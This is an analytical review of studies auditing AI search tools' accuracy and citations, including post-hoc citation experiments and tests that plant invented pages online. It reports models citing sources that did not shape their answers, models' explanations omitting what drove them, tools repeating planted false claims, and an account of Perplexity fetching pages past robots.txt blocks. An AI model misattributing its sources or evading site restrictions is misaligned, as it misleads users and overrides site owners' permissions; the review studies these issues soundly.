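*Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time in Google's own tests and is more accurate with search. This does not establish that search cut the error rate from 28% to 9%. The 28% probably comes from SimpleQA Verified, which measures what a model can recall without search and on which Google DeepMind (2025) reports an accuracy of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

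But the two figures cover different questions. SimpleQA Verified has only about a quarter as many questions as SimpleQA, while Oumi's 9% covers the 1,609 overviews whose sources it could read. Google says it shows an overview only when it has high confidence in the answer, so some of the hardest questions may have dropped out. The models may differ too, since Google uses a custom version of Gemini for overviews, and The Decoder thinks it was probably based on the smaller Flash model. The 28% also counts every question Gemini 3 Pro didn't answer correctly, including any it declined. If it had declined 10% of the questions, its rate of wrong answers would be 18%. Search very likely reduces errors on questions like these, but we can't work out by how much by subtracting 9 from 28.

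Multiplying the 9% by Google's search traffic is no more reliable. Chandler's article estimates up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or 4.5% of the roughly five trillion searches Google handles, but only 13.7% of the trending searches in the other audit produced an overview. OpenAI also chose SimpleQA's questions partly because at least one of its older models had answered them incorrectly, so the error rate on everyday searches could be quite different.

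### The attached source or any source

Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it. A stricter test is whether the page linked to that particular claim supports it. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured both in *DeepTRACE*. They put 303 questions to nine search tools and deep research agents through the public websites, and reported results as of August 2025. Some questions came from experts, such as one about models used in computational hydrology. Others were loaded questions on debated topics, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels.

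For each answer, the researchers recorded which sources each statement cited and which sources actually supported it. They then computed

citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations

unsupported share = relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ all relevant statements

A relevant statement is one that helps answer the question, unlike an introduction or a pleasantry. In the method's worked example, an answer has six relevant statements and seven citations. Four of the citations are accurate, so citation accuracy is 57%. Yet only one of the six statements, or 17%, has no support from any listed source. Critics and defenders of a tool could therefore accurately quote different figures for the same answer.

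| Tool | Citation accuracy | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com Deep Research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

*DeepTRACE*, a 2026 poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports citation accuracy of 40% to 80%. The bottom of that range is uncertain because Gemini's figure is 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in the table. GPT-5 with ordinary web search falls below the range. The other three search tools had citation accuracy of 40% to 68%, and 23% to 47% of their statements were unsupported.

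The more extreme results deserve some suspicion. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements, of which the judge considered about seven relevant. If 97.5% of those had no support, there would be only one supported relevant statement in every six reports. Yet each report had about six citations, and 58% of them were accurate. Nearly all the accurate citations must then be attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant, which is hard to believe of a research report. GPT-5 Deep Research's scores for relevance, necessary sources and thoroughness of citation are all exactly 87.5%, and its unsupported share is exactly 12.5%. That would be a strange coincidence for averages over 303 answers.

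The judge was also fairly weak. Its verdicts on 100 pairs of statements and sources had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human annotators. If half the pairs were truly supported and errors were equally common in both directions, about 19% of its verdicts would have been wrong. *DeepTRACE* is good evidence that citations in these products were often inaccurate in 2025, but its scores are a poor basis for ranking the products.

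### How much text a citation covers

Many reports put one link at the end of a paragraph, and an auditor must decide which sentences it is supposed to support. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) assigns each citation to every uncited sentence before it in the same passage. If a five-sentence paragraph has only one link, at the end, that link has to support all five sentences. This matches how readers often interpret such a link, but it penalises a model that uses the link to source only the last sentence.

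Researchers at the consulting firm PwC ran 14 models in their own deep research agent, so their results don't describe consumer products directly. They drew on a pool of 130 questions, but every published success rate is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests that each model answered about 30. For each citation, a judge model scored whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supported the facts in the claim.

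| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The links in GPT-5.4's reports almost always lead to a page on the right subject, but about half the time the page does not support the report's claim. Spot checks of the headline alone would therefore miss most of the failures.

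The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures whether the cited sources support the claims. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. HALLUHARD's results are somewhat reassuring, since Opus 4.5 with search also did much better than GPT-5.2 on its research questions.

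The newer models in the table did not do better than the older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22.6 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11.1 points below GPT-5.2. With about 30 questions per model, some of the difference may be noise. The newer models may also have searched more, and in a second experiment support was lower when models searched more.

In that experiment, the researchers limited how many tool calls (searches and similar actions) two models could make. With a limit of two calls, the cited pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80.0% of Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, support fell to 16.7% and 57.9%, although the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came as the limit rose from two calls to ten.

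Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload and suggest that models that read more pages are more likely to mix up which page said what. That is plausible, but the counting method could also produce some of the decline. A model that has read more will probably write longer passages, and if it doesn't add links at the same rate, each link has to cover more sentences. A longer report may also combine several pages to draw conclusions that no single page supports, and these would fail the test, as a human researcher's synthesis often would.

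More searching could make a report more accurate while making its individual citations worse, so the decline does not mean that more searching makes answers less accurate. In the *DRNOISE* experiment with false pages, GPT-5.4 often went wrong because it stopped searching too early.

### Medical and news answers

In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Kevin Wu and colleagues used a system called SourceCheckup to test whether cited sources supported AI answers to 800 medical questions. A language model split the answers into statements and compared each one with the cited sources, and doctors checked a sample of its decisions. The sources failed to fully support between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model that wrote them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of responses contained at least one such statement.

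The 50% to 90% range refers to whole responses that lacked full support, and most of the models tested had no web access. Xu and colleagues, apparently describing this study, misquote it as the share of *statements* that lacked full support in tests of models with web access. For GPT-4o with search, 30% of statements lacked support, while nearly 50% of responses lacked full support.

GPT-4o's 30% is also much higher than the roughly 5% of health claims that lacked support in AI Overviews, but the two figures don't show that Google's system is six times as reliable. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches, and they counted a claim as supported if any cited page supported it. Google's product may well be better, since it is newer and Google says it takes extra care with health.

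The largest audit of news answers used journalists instead of a judge model. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to have them assess answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major accuracy errors, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

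These are shares of whole answers, so they can't be compared with the 11% of claims in AI Overviews. The threshold for failure also differs. A journalist might overlook a minor unsourced detail that a claim-by-claim audit would count as a failure. A journalist might also mark down an answer with no links, which would give some audits nothing to check. People are also more able than a judge model to notice that an answer is out of date. However, the broadcasters were judging how AI companies used news, and EBU (2025) was pressing regulators to act on that subject.

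The BBC had run a similar test earlier in 2025. The international results are not directly comparable with it, but the EBU and BBC also compared the BBC's own results from the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. In the later round, the share was about a third for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and about half for Gemini.

The EBU said in 2025 that it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not seem to have published a new round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still using the October 2025 figures at a United Nations side event in July 2026. All four companies have changed their models since October 2025, so the 45% figure applies to earlier versions of their products.

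## Why answers and citations do not reveal how retrieval works

An audit can show that an answer is right and that the linked page supports it, but not how the tool produced the answer, because several different processes would have given the same answer and link. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit more than one explanation and that more data of the same kind won't help. Auditing a thousand answers instead of a hundred gives a more precise error rate, but it usually doesn't rule out any of the explanations.

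Bayes' rule makes the point exact. For two explanations A and B of what happened inside a tool,

odds of A against B after the audit = odds before the audit × P(observations | A) ÷ P(observations | B)

If A and B make the observed answers and citations equally likely, the ratio is 1 and the audit leaves the odds unchanged. Most answers contain no clue to where they came from, but some do. A correct answer about this morning's news can't have come from training, and an answer that reproduces a page's odd misspelling probably came from that page.

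### Rival explanations of one answer

Suppose a tool writes that Aldermere's suspension bridge opened in 1934 and links to a council web page that gives this date. At least five processes could have produced this answer and citation, and they fail in different circumstances.

| What happened | When the same process would fail |
|---|---|
| The model read the page and used it | The page is wrong |
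| The model saw only a snippet from the search results | The next sentence on the page qualifies the date |
| The tool used a stored copy of the page | The council has since corrected the page |
| The model remembered the date, then searched for a page that agreed | The model remembers wrongly, or the fact is newer than its training |
| A separate component matched the finished sentence to the page | The component picks a page that only looks similar |

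A reader who follows the link finds 1934 in every case. Anthropic's research system uses the last process, with a separate citation agent. According to Anthropic, this step "ensures all claims are properly attributed to their sources". Matching can check whether a page supports a claim, but not whether the claim came from that page. In this system, the claim will often have come from that page, because the agents search before they write.

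An invented citation is just as ambiguous. If the date is right but the link leads to a council page that never existed, the model may have written both from memory, searched, found nothing and made up an address, or read the real page and copied its address incorrectly. A separate citation component could also have caused the error, or the tool could have copied a bad link from a page it read. Making the model search more often would help if it hadn't searched, but it wouldn't prevent copying errors.

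### Two tools with the same error rate

Two hypothetical tools each get 5% of an auditor's questions wrong and cite a supporting page for every correct answer. One, the retrieval tool, runs on a model that can answer few of the questions without searching, and it takes its answers from the pages it finds. The other, the memory tool, runs on a model that can answer most of them without searching, and it searches only for pages that support its answers. All the figures in this table are invented.

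| Wrong answers | Retrieval tool | Memory tool |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's questions, search on | 5% | 5% |
| The same questions, search off | 70% | 5% |
| Questions about last week's events, search on | 5% | 90% |
| The auditor's questions, with a false page in the results | 90% | 5% |

The audit covers only the top row, but the other rows matter to users. If a fifth of their questions concern last week's events, the retrieval tool still gets 5% wrong, while the memory tool gets 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22% wrong. If instead a tenth of searches return a false page, the retrieval tool gets 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90% = 13.5% wrong, while the memory tool gets 5% wrong.

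Turning search off is the easiest of these tests to run. If a tool does as well without search, retrieval did not raise its accuracy on those questions. But the tool may still have taken its answers from the pages when search was on, which the false-page test would show.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports something close to this comparison for real systems. The researchers removed the search tools from several models and gave each four attempts at questions from BrowseComp, a widely used test of difficult web searches. MiniMax M2.5, an open Chinese model, still got 44.5% of the questions right at least once. The researchers then commissioned 335 new questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. On these, every model scored below 2% without tools.

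| Accuracy with search | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |

GLM 5.1 led by 16.6 points on the older questions and trailed by 3.7 on the new ones, which fits the idea that it owed more of its score on the older ones to memory. The new questions do not seem inherently harder, since human searchers solved 31% of them and 30% of the older ones. Still, the same three models took the top three places on both tests, and the rank correlation across all eleven was 0.74. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), another test built on fresh facts, shows a similar dependence on search, as accuracy was below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them.

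LiveBrowseComp also tested six models with search on but with every document that supported the right answer removed. On average, the models solved 6.2% of questions in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% without search. The paper concludes that models use search largely to confirm their own guesses. That may be right, but a model could also have good reason to drop a guess when it finds no support for it, and this scoring gives no credit for abstaining.

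### Evidence of post-hoc citation

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. Most audits test only for support. In one of the paper's examples, a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that agrees. The output is the same whether the model drew the answer from the document or from its training.

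Their experiment used Command R+, a large model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model answered questions from Natural Questions with five Wikipedia passages in its context. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. They treated a citation to the altered passage as a sign of post-hoc citation, because a few stray words do not support an answer.

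Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but not previously cited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The 12% figure, and apparently the other two, covers only cases in which the original statement reappeared, which happened 63% to 70% of the time.

The 57% figure is the rate at which one model cited an altered passage in the condition where it did so most often. Rao and colleagues, for example, wrongly summarise it as the share of citations in RAG answers that are post-hoc. Ordinary passages do not have the model's own words added to the end, so the rate in normal use could be much lower.

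Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. They also added a control run with nothing pasted in, which the original test lacked. When they altered relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other datasets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a dataset based on web pages. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better.

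The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. With no change, the model cited 100% of them somewhere in the answer, so the 79% to 90% it cited after the change is not evidence of a large effect. When only citations attached to the sentence in question are counted, the pasted words moved 11% to 20% of them.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan pasted four words of the answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

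This shows that a citation can change while the answer stays the same. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the model may well have read the article about Ledger both times. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that, because the altered passage now contains the words of the answer, citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

Page layout also affects citations. Selvam and Ghosh kept GPT-5.4's searches and results fixed but rewrote one page either as plain prose or with headings and lists. The version with headings and lists received about half a citation more per answer. When they regenerated answers from identical material, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite the page changed. A single citation is therefore a noisy measure of what the model tends to cite, and an even less reliable measure of what it used.

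van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They ran simple questions once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values between the runs to find which ones controlled whether a citation appeared. The decision relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. In this model at least, citing and answering are partly separate processes.

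*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports the most direct test of where answers come from. The researchers gave six open models questions with retrieved passages, changed a date or other number throughout the passages, and asked again. If a model still gave the original value, they counted the answer as coming from memory. For example, after they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, one model still gave the correct date, 1037, and cited two of the altered passages.

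Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory. Among the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers carried a citation, about the same share as for answers that followed the passages. The rates of answering from memory are lower than Wallat and colleagues' rates partly because they measure whether an answer came from memory instead of the passages, not whether pasting in a few words can change which source is cited.

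Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checkers were no better than chance at identifying answers given from memory. They explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. This explanation fits ordinary answers but not this experiment, in which the edited passages contradicted the remembered value. The checkers were small language models and evidently missed the contradiction, which a stronger judge might have caught. With unedited passages, however, even a perfect judge would find nothing wrong, because the cited passage would support the claim.

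These experiments show that post-hoc citation happens, but not how often it happens in consumer tools. The researchers chose the passages or the search tool themselves, and the largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested has 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading commercial models have. Within the Qwen family, the share of answers from memory generally rose with size, from 1.2% to 13.3%, but nobody knows whether the trend continues in larger models.

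### What stale links can show

Rao and colleagues try to infer from outputs alone whether a tool retrieves. A search index contains some pages that have since gone offline, so a tool that retrieves should sometimes return links to these pages, called stale links. They therefore read the many stale links from OpenAI's deep research agent and the Claude models as a sign of retrieval. Four other OpenAI models returned dead links but no stale ones, which they consider consistent with links that did not come from search results. They add that "we cannot confirm this without access to the internal retrieval pipeline".

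GPT-4o Search Preview, one of the four, returned 387 links. About 34 were dead, and none of those were stale. By comparison, about 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent were stale. If GPT-4o Search Preview's dead links were stale at the same rate, the chance of finding no stale links among 34 would be 0.35³⁴, which is effectively zero. This is strong evidence that the two systems' dead links differ.

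But a tool can retrieve properly and still return no stale links if its index is fresh. If a share s of the pages in the index have gone offline, and each link is an independent draw from it, then

P(no stale links among 387) = (1 − s)³⁸⁷

| Share of the index that is offline | Chance of no stale links |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 46% |
| 0.5% | 14% |
| 1.1% (the stale rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro with search) | 1.4% |
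| 5.2% (the stale rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | about 0% |

The result rules out an index as out of date as Claude's appears to have been, but it is only weak evidence against an index in which one page in 500 is offline. With such an index, something else would have to explain the 34 dead links, but garbled addresses or tracking codes would explain them just as well as a failure to search would.

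The other 353 links, which were not dead, also weaken the inference. They make up about 91% of the total, well above the 40% to 70% of valid links that Kevin Wu and colleagues found for models without web access. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but it suggests that GPT-4o Search Preview got many of its links from a search. The figures fit better if the tool retrieved most addresses and wrote some itself than if it retrieved none.

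Stale links aren't conclusive proof of retrieval either, because a model can remember an address from its training data that has since gone dead. Some evidence does support Rao and colleagues' interpretation. They report that Wu and colleagues looked up invalid links in the same archive and found copies of few of them, so memory doesn't seem to produce many stale links. A large share of stale links is therefore decent evidence that a tool's addresses came from an index, but it doesn't show that the model read those pages or based its answer on them.

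### Asking the tool

A user can ask a tool how it found something, but the reply is also generated text and, like the answer, may not reveal where the information came from. If the model produced 1934 from its training data and then found the council's page, the tool could reply that the date is on the council's website. That would be true, but it would omit that the date came from the training data.

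The model may also lack information about how retrieval was carried out. When one component searches and another adds the citations, the component that writes the answer may not receive a record of either step. A model that receives a page as plain text may have no indication of whether the text came from the live site or a stored copy.

Even a model that can see the full record may not describe its own processing accurately. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, reviews research in which models settled on an answer before writing the reasoning for it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that something in the prompt drove models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned it. The legal study addresses the same problem in citations, where a model cites a real and accurate authority that its verdict does not depend on.

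A tool's account of its retrieval can still be a useful lead. If the account includes which page the tool opened and when, someone with access to the product's logs can check those details, although logs are often incomplete.

### What interventions can rule out

van Dort and Heuss write that faithfulness "is not observable from input-output behavior alone". That is right about watching a tool answer questions, but too strong if it includes experiments. Abbas and colleagues classified answers using only what went into the model and what came out. They could do so because they changed the input in a way that made the rival explanations predict different outputs.

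Suppose a researcher could change the date on the council's page from 1934 to 1937. If the tool then answered 1937, and no other page gave that date, the answer could not have come from memory alone. If the tool still answered 1934, the researcher could not tell from that alone whether the model had relied on memory, the tool had used a stored copy or another page, or the model had read the new date and rejected it as wrong.

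A test can give a false result if the researcher overlooks any way the model could have got the answer. Abbas and colleagues first changed the values in the text of the passages but not in the titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. A model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title, but they counted the answer as coming from memory. When they corrected this and excluded questions that already contained the value, the rate of answers attributed to memory for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

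The size of the change also matters. Qwen2.5-7B gave the original date in 4.6% of cases when dates were moved by two to five years, but in 16.3% when they were moved by 120 to 200 years. The test therefore partly measures how often a model reasonably rejects an absurd claim. Larger models may also flag the change. When passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, Qwen2.5-14B repeated the date but warned that it could be a mistake. It gave such warnings in about a quarter of all cases, while the smaller Qwen models almost never did.

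It is also hard to tell where an answer came from when the model's memory and the page agree, as they usually do for well-known facts. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the answers that Abbas and colleagues classified, yet in 191 of those it gave the value in the edited passage instead. For those 191, either memory or the original passage may have been enough to produce the original answer. If so, removing only one would not have changed the answer, and the question of which one produced it may have no clear answer.

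Invented facts avoid this difficulty because nobody had written them down before the test, so a model can't have learned them in training. Researchers can also use them to test consumer tools by publishing pages of their own, even if they can't edit a council's website.

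## Tests with pages planted on the live web

In a planted-page test, researchers put an invented fact online, check that a tool can't already supply it, and then keep asking the tool about it. If the fact turns up in an answer, the tool almost certainly got it from the page. This is the strongest evidence of retrieval that an outsider can get from a behavioural test, because an ordinary answer could have come from too many other places.

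Suppose researchers invent a footbridge in Aldermere and publish a page saying it has 7,316 blue tiles. Before publication, a tool replies that it can find no such bridge. Three days after publication, it gives the number of tiles. The number is a marker, a detail the tool could find only on that page. A tool guessing a four-digit number at random would pick 7,316 about once in 9,000 attempts, and a second marker would make coincidence even less likely.

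### What the controls are for

The topic has to be new to the model, and the markers have to be hard to guess. A model with no information about an engineering method might still write that it "improves efficiency", so that phrase would be useless as a marker. The question must not contain the marker either, since a tool can repeat it without finding the planted page.

Asking the tool about the planted fact before publishing the page catches accidents, such as an invented name that belongs to a real product. Repeating the question on several days after publication matters because indexes take time to update and answers vary. If a tool gives the planted fact in 20% of its answers, a single question will miss it 80% of the time, but seven independent questions will all miss it only about 21% of the time.

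Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented "bixonimania", an eyelid condition supposedly linked to blue light from screens. She wanted to show students how information passes through training data, she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Her team described the condition in two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. Several chatbots then presented it as real. Futurism reports that ChatGPT told the journal *Nature* the condition was probably made up, then said a few days later that it was real. The test could not show whether the chatbots found the disease through a live search or had picked it up in training, since even an invented topic can stop being new to a model.

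The last control is a matched comparison page. Researchers publish nearly the same content twice and change one thing, such as the website, to see whether that affects what the tools pick up.

### A made-up protocol in ten search tools

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, used all these controls on the public versions of ten tools: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI search, and the Chinese tools DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao.

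The researchers, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, invented the Cactus Gravity Protocol. It supposedly reduced cavitation (the formation of vapour bubbles) in fuel tanks by 94.7% in simulated microgravity, according to white paper SOFDI-WP-2026-0371 from an institute that does not exist. Before publishing anything, they asked all ten tools about it and calculated

prior presence = tools that gave a substantive answer ÷ 10

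The researchers required the share of tools giving a substantive answer to be below 0.05. With ten tools, one such answer would have made the share 0.1 and ruled the topic out. Two researchers labelled the answers independently. When they couldn't agree, they chose the label that made a positive result harder to get, so they labelled disputed answers as prior knowledge before publication and as having no marker afterwards.

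In April 2026, they published articles about the protocol on nine websites and asked each tool five questions a day for a week. Eight of the ten tools cited at least one of the articles. The table covers each tool's answers starting on the day it first cited one.

| Tool | Answers | Cited a planted page | Contained a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
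| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |
| Qwen, DeepSeek | – | Never | – |
| All | 205 | 63% | 32% |

Counting from the first citation makes the rates look high, because it leaves out the days when a tool found nothing. The 129 answers that cited a planted page are 63% of the 205 in the table, but about 37% of the 350 that a full week of questions would produce. Yuanbao's five answers apparently all come from the last day, so in a six-day test it would have been one of the tools that never cited the protocol.

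The tools used the planted pages on the other two topics much less often. One topic was a real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which the researchers added an invented statistic, and the other was an invented keyboard. Only three tools cited the planted pages on each topic. Again counting from the first citation, markers appeared in 3 of 85 answers about programmers and 4 of 85 about the keyboard. Across all three topics and the whole week, 176 of 1,004 responses cited a planted page and 75 contained a marker.

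Liu and colleagues suggest that existing material on a subject crowds out a new page. This explanation fits the debate about programmers. The keyboard was as new as the protocol, but searches for which keyboard to buy can bring up pages about real ones. The topics and the types of question changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Ten further topics

The researchers then invented ten more topics, including a skewer shop, a television show and a photography project, and published three pages on each. They asked all ten tools three questions about each topic every day for a week, which gave 2,100 responses. Of these, 680 (32.4%) cited a planted page and 604 (28.8%) contained a marker. Nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one answer. The tools cited a planted page at least once in 49 of the 100 pairings of tool and topic.

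The published confidence interval for the citation rate, 30.4% to 34.4%, is too narrow because it was calculated as if the 2,100 responses were independent. Each tool answered the same three questions about each topic seven days in a row, and the citation rate ranged from zero for one topic to 58% for another. Treating the ten topics as the sample widens the interval to roughly 21% to 44%.

Even the wider interval applies only to tests like this one, in which the researchers made up topics with no competing pages and published on sites that the tools already cited often. The 32.4% therefore doesn't estimate how often a new page gets into answers to ordinary questions.

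### When the citation and the marker come apart

At least 76 of the 2,100 responses cited a planted page but contained no marker. Perplexity did this in all 13 of its answers that cited an article about the Cactus Gravity Protocol.

A citation without a marker shows that the tool received the page's address, but it is weak evidence that the page shaped the answer. The model may have seen only a snippet without the markers, or read the page and summarised it in general terms. It may also have left out the figures as unreliable, which would be good judgement. Or it may have written a plausible answer from the name alone and added the citation afterwards.

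A marker without a citation is stronger evidence that the model used the page's content, but weaker evidence of how the content reached it. The model may have read the page without citing it, or read another page that had copied the text. A tool that remembers past conversations could also repeat an earlier answer, so Liu and colleagues turned off memory wherever a tool allowed it.

Their published totals imply that at least two responses contained planted details when the tool had not yet cited a planted page on that topic. The three original topics produced 75 responses with a marker over the whole week, but only 73 came on or after the day the tool first cited such a page. The other two came before that day or from a tool that never cited one. Two responses are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a tool's citations are not always a complete list of what it used.

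### When nothing appears

DeepSeek did not cite a planted page on any of the original three topics or the ten further ones. But when the same researchers asked each tool 120 ordinary questions in March 2026, DeepSeek gave citations in 86.7% of its answers, 970 citations in all. A tool's failure to cite planted pages therefore does not show that it has no retrieval.

A planted fact appears only if several steps succeed:

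P(fact appears) = P(page is in the index) × P(query finds it) × P(page reaches the model) × P(model uses it)

If each step has a 60% chance, the fact appears 13% of the time. A tool like this would miss all ten topics about a quarter of the time if the topics were independent. They weren't independent, because all the pages were on the same three websites, and an index that left out those sites would miss every topic.

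None of the tools in the study picked up an invented aroma storage box, apparently because they misread its name or rewrote it into a search for something else. Qwen never cited the Cactus Gravity Protocol, but it cited the pages about programmers and the keyboard on the first day. Testing Qwen only on the protocol would have wrongly suggested that it doesn't cite planted pages.

The matched comparison pages support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations and put one of each pair on a site that the tools often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared first in every pair. In the most extreme case, 40 articles on a self-hosted site went uncited for a week. The tools were clearly able to retrieve pages, since they were citing the matching article elsewhere.

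### Cloudflare's test with unindexed domains

A planted page can also help show how a tool reached it. Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed. It added a robots.txt file, which asks automated visitors to stay away, and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. It then asked Perplexity about the domains by name. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) reports that Perplexity described the domains' content in detail.

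No search index contained these pages, so Perplexity or a service acting for it must have fetched them directly. The questions supplied the address, so the test doesn't show whether Perplexity would have found the pages on its own.

Cloudflare could also see requests arriving, which most outsiders can't. It reports that when it blocked the declared crawler, requests came from another crawler that presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. When it blocked that too, Perplexity's answers drew on other websites and lost the specific details. This is the most useful part of the test, because the content of the answers changed with access to the page. But Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, and it didn't publish how many questions it asked or how often the details disappeared.

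Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) disputes that the three to six million undeclared requests a day Cloudflare counted across its network were Perplexity's. Perplexity replied that they came from BrowserBase, a separate browser service that it used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If that is right, Cloudflare greatly overstated the scale of the behaviour, but this would not explain how the content of the test domains got into Perplexity's answers. Perplexity's statement that its assistant visits relevant websites when a user asks a question does explain it. The two companies disagree about permission and identity much more than about whether retrieval took place.

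In the same test, by contrast, ChatGPT read the robots.txt file and stopped, following the site's instructions. A researcher who saw only the answers might have concluded that ChatGPT could not open web pages.

### Stored copies and restricted pages

Perplexity wrote in 2025 that it fetches pages when a user asks and does not store them. But its *Motion to Dismiss the First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in Reddit's lawsuit, describes the company's retrieval as indexing public content. Both descriptions could be true of different requests.

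Deleting a planted page can help show whether a tool fetches pages live or relies on a stored copy. Liu and colleagues deleted all their original articles after eleven days and kept asking questions for four more. Doubao cited the deleted articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol throughout those four days, and several other tools did so occasionally. These tools must have kept some record of the pages, because a tool that opened each page afresh would have found nothing.

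Reddit tried to further limit how a planted page could reach Perplexity. According to its *Complaint* (2025), Reddit created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and Perplexity reproduced the contents within hours. Reddit concludes that Perplexity or one of its suppliers copied the post from Google's search results, but this depends on the restriction having worked. Perplexity responds that Reddit never alleged that Perplexity itself accessed Google. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that a federal judge let most of the case proceed after finding the claims plausible, which is not a finding that they are true.

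### The hot dog champion

The best-known test with a planted page had far fewer controls. In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted an article on his own website ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota championship that never took place. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

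A company is unlikely to retrain a model within a day, so retrieval is by far the best explanation. Claude's result is harder to interpret because Claude may not have searched, may not have found the article, or may have found it and recognised it as a joke.

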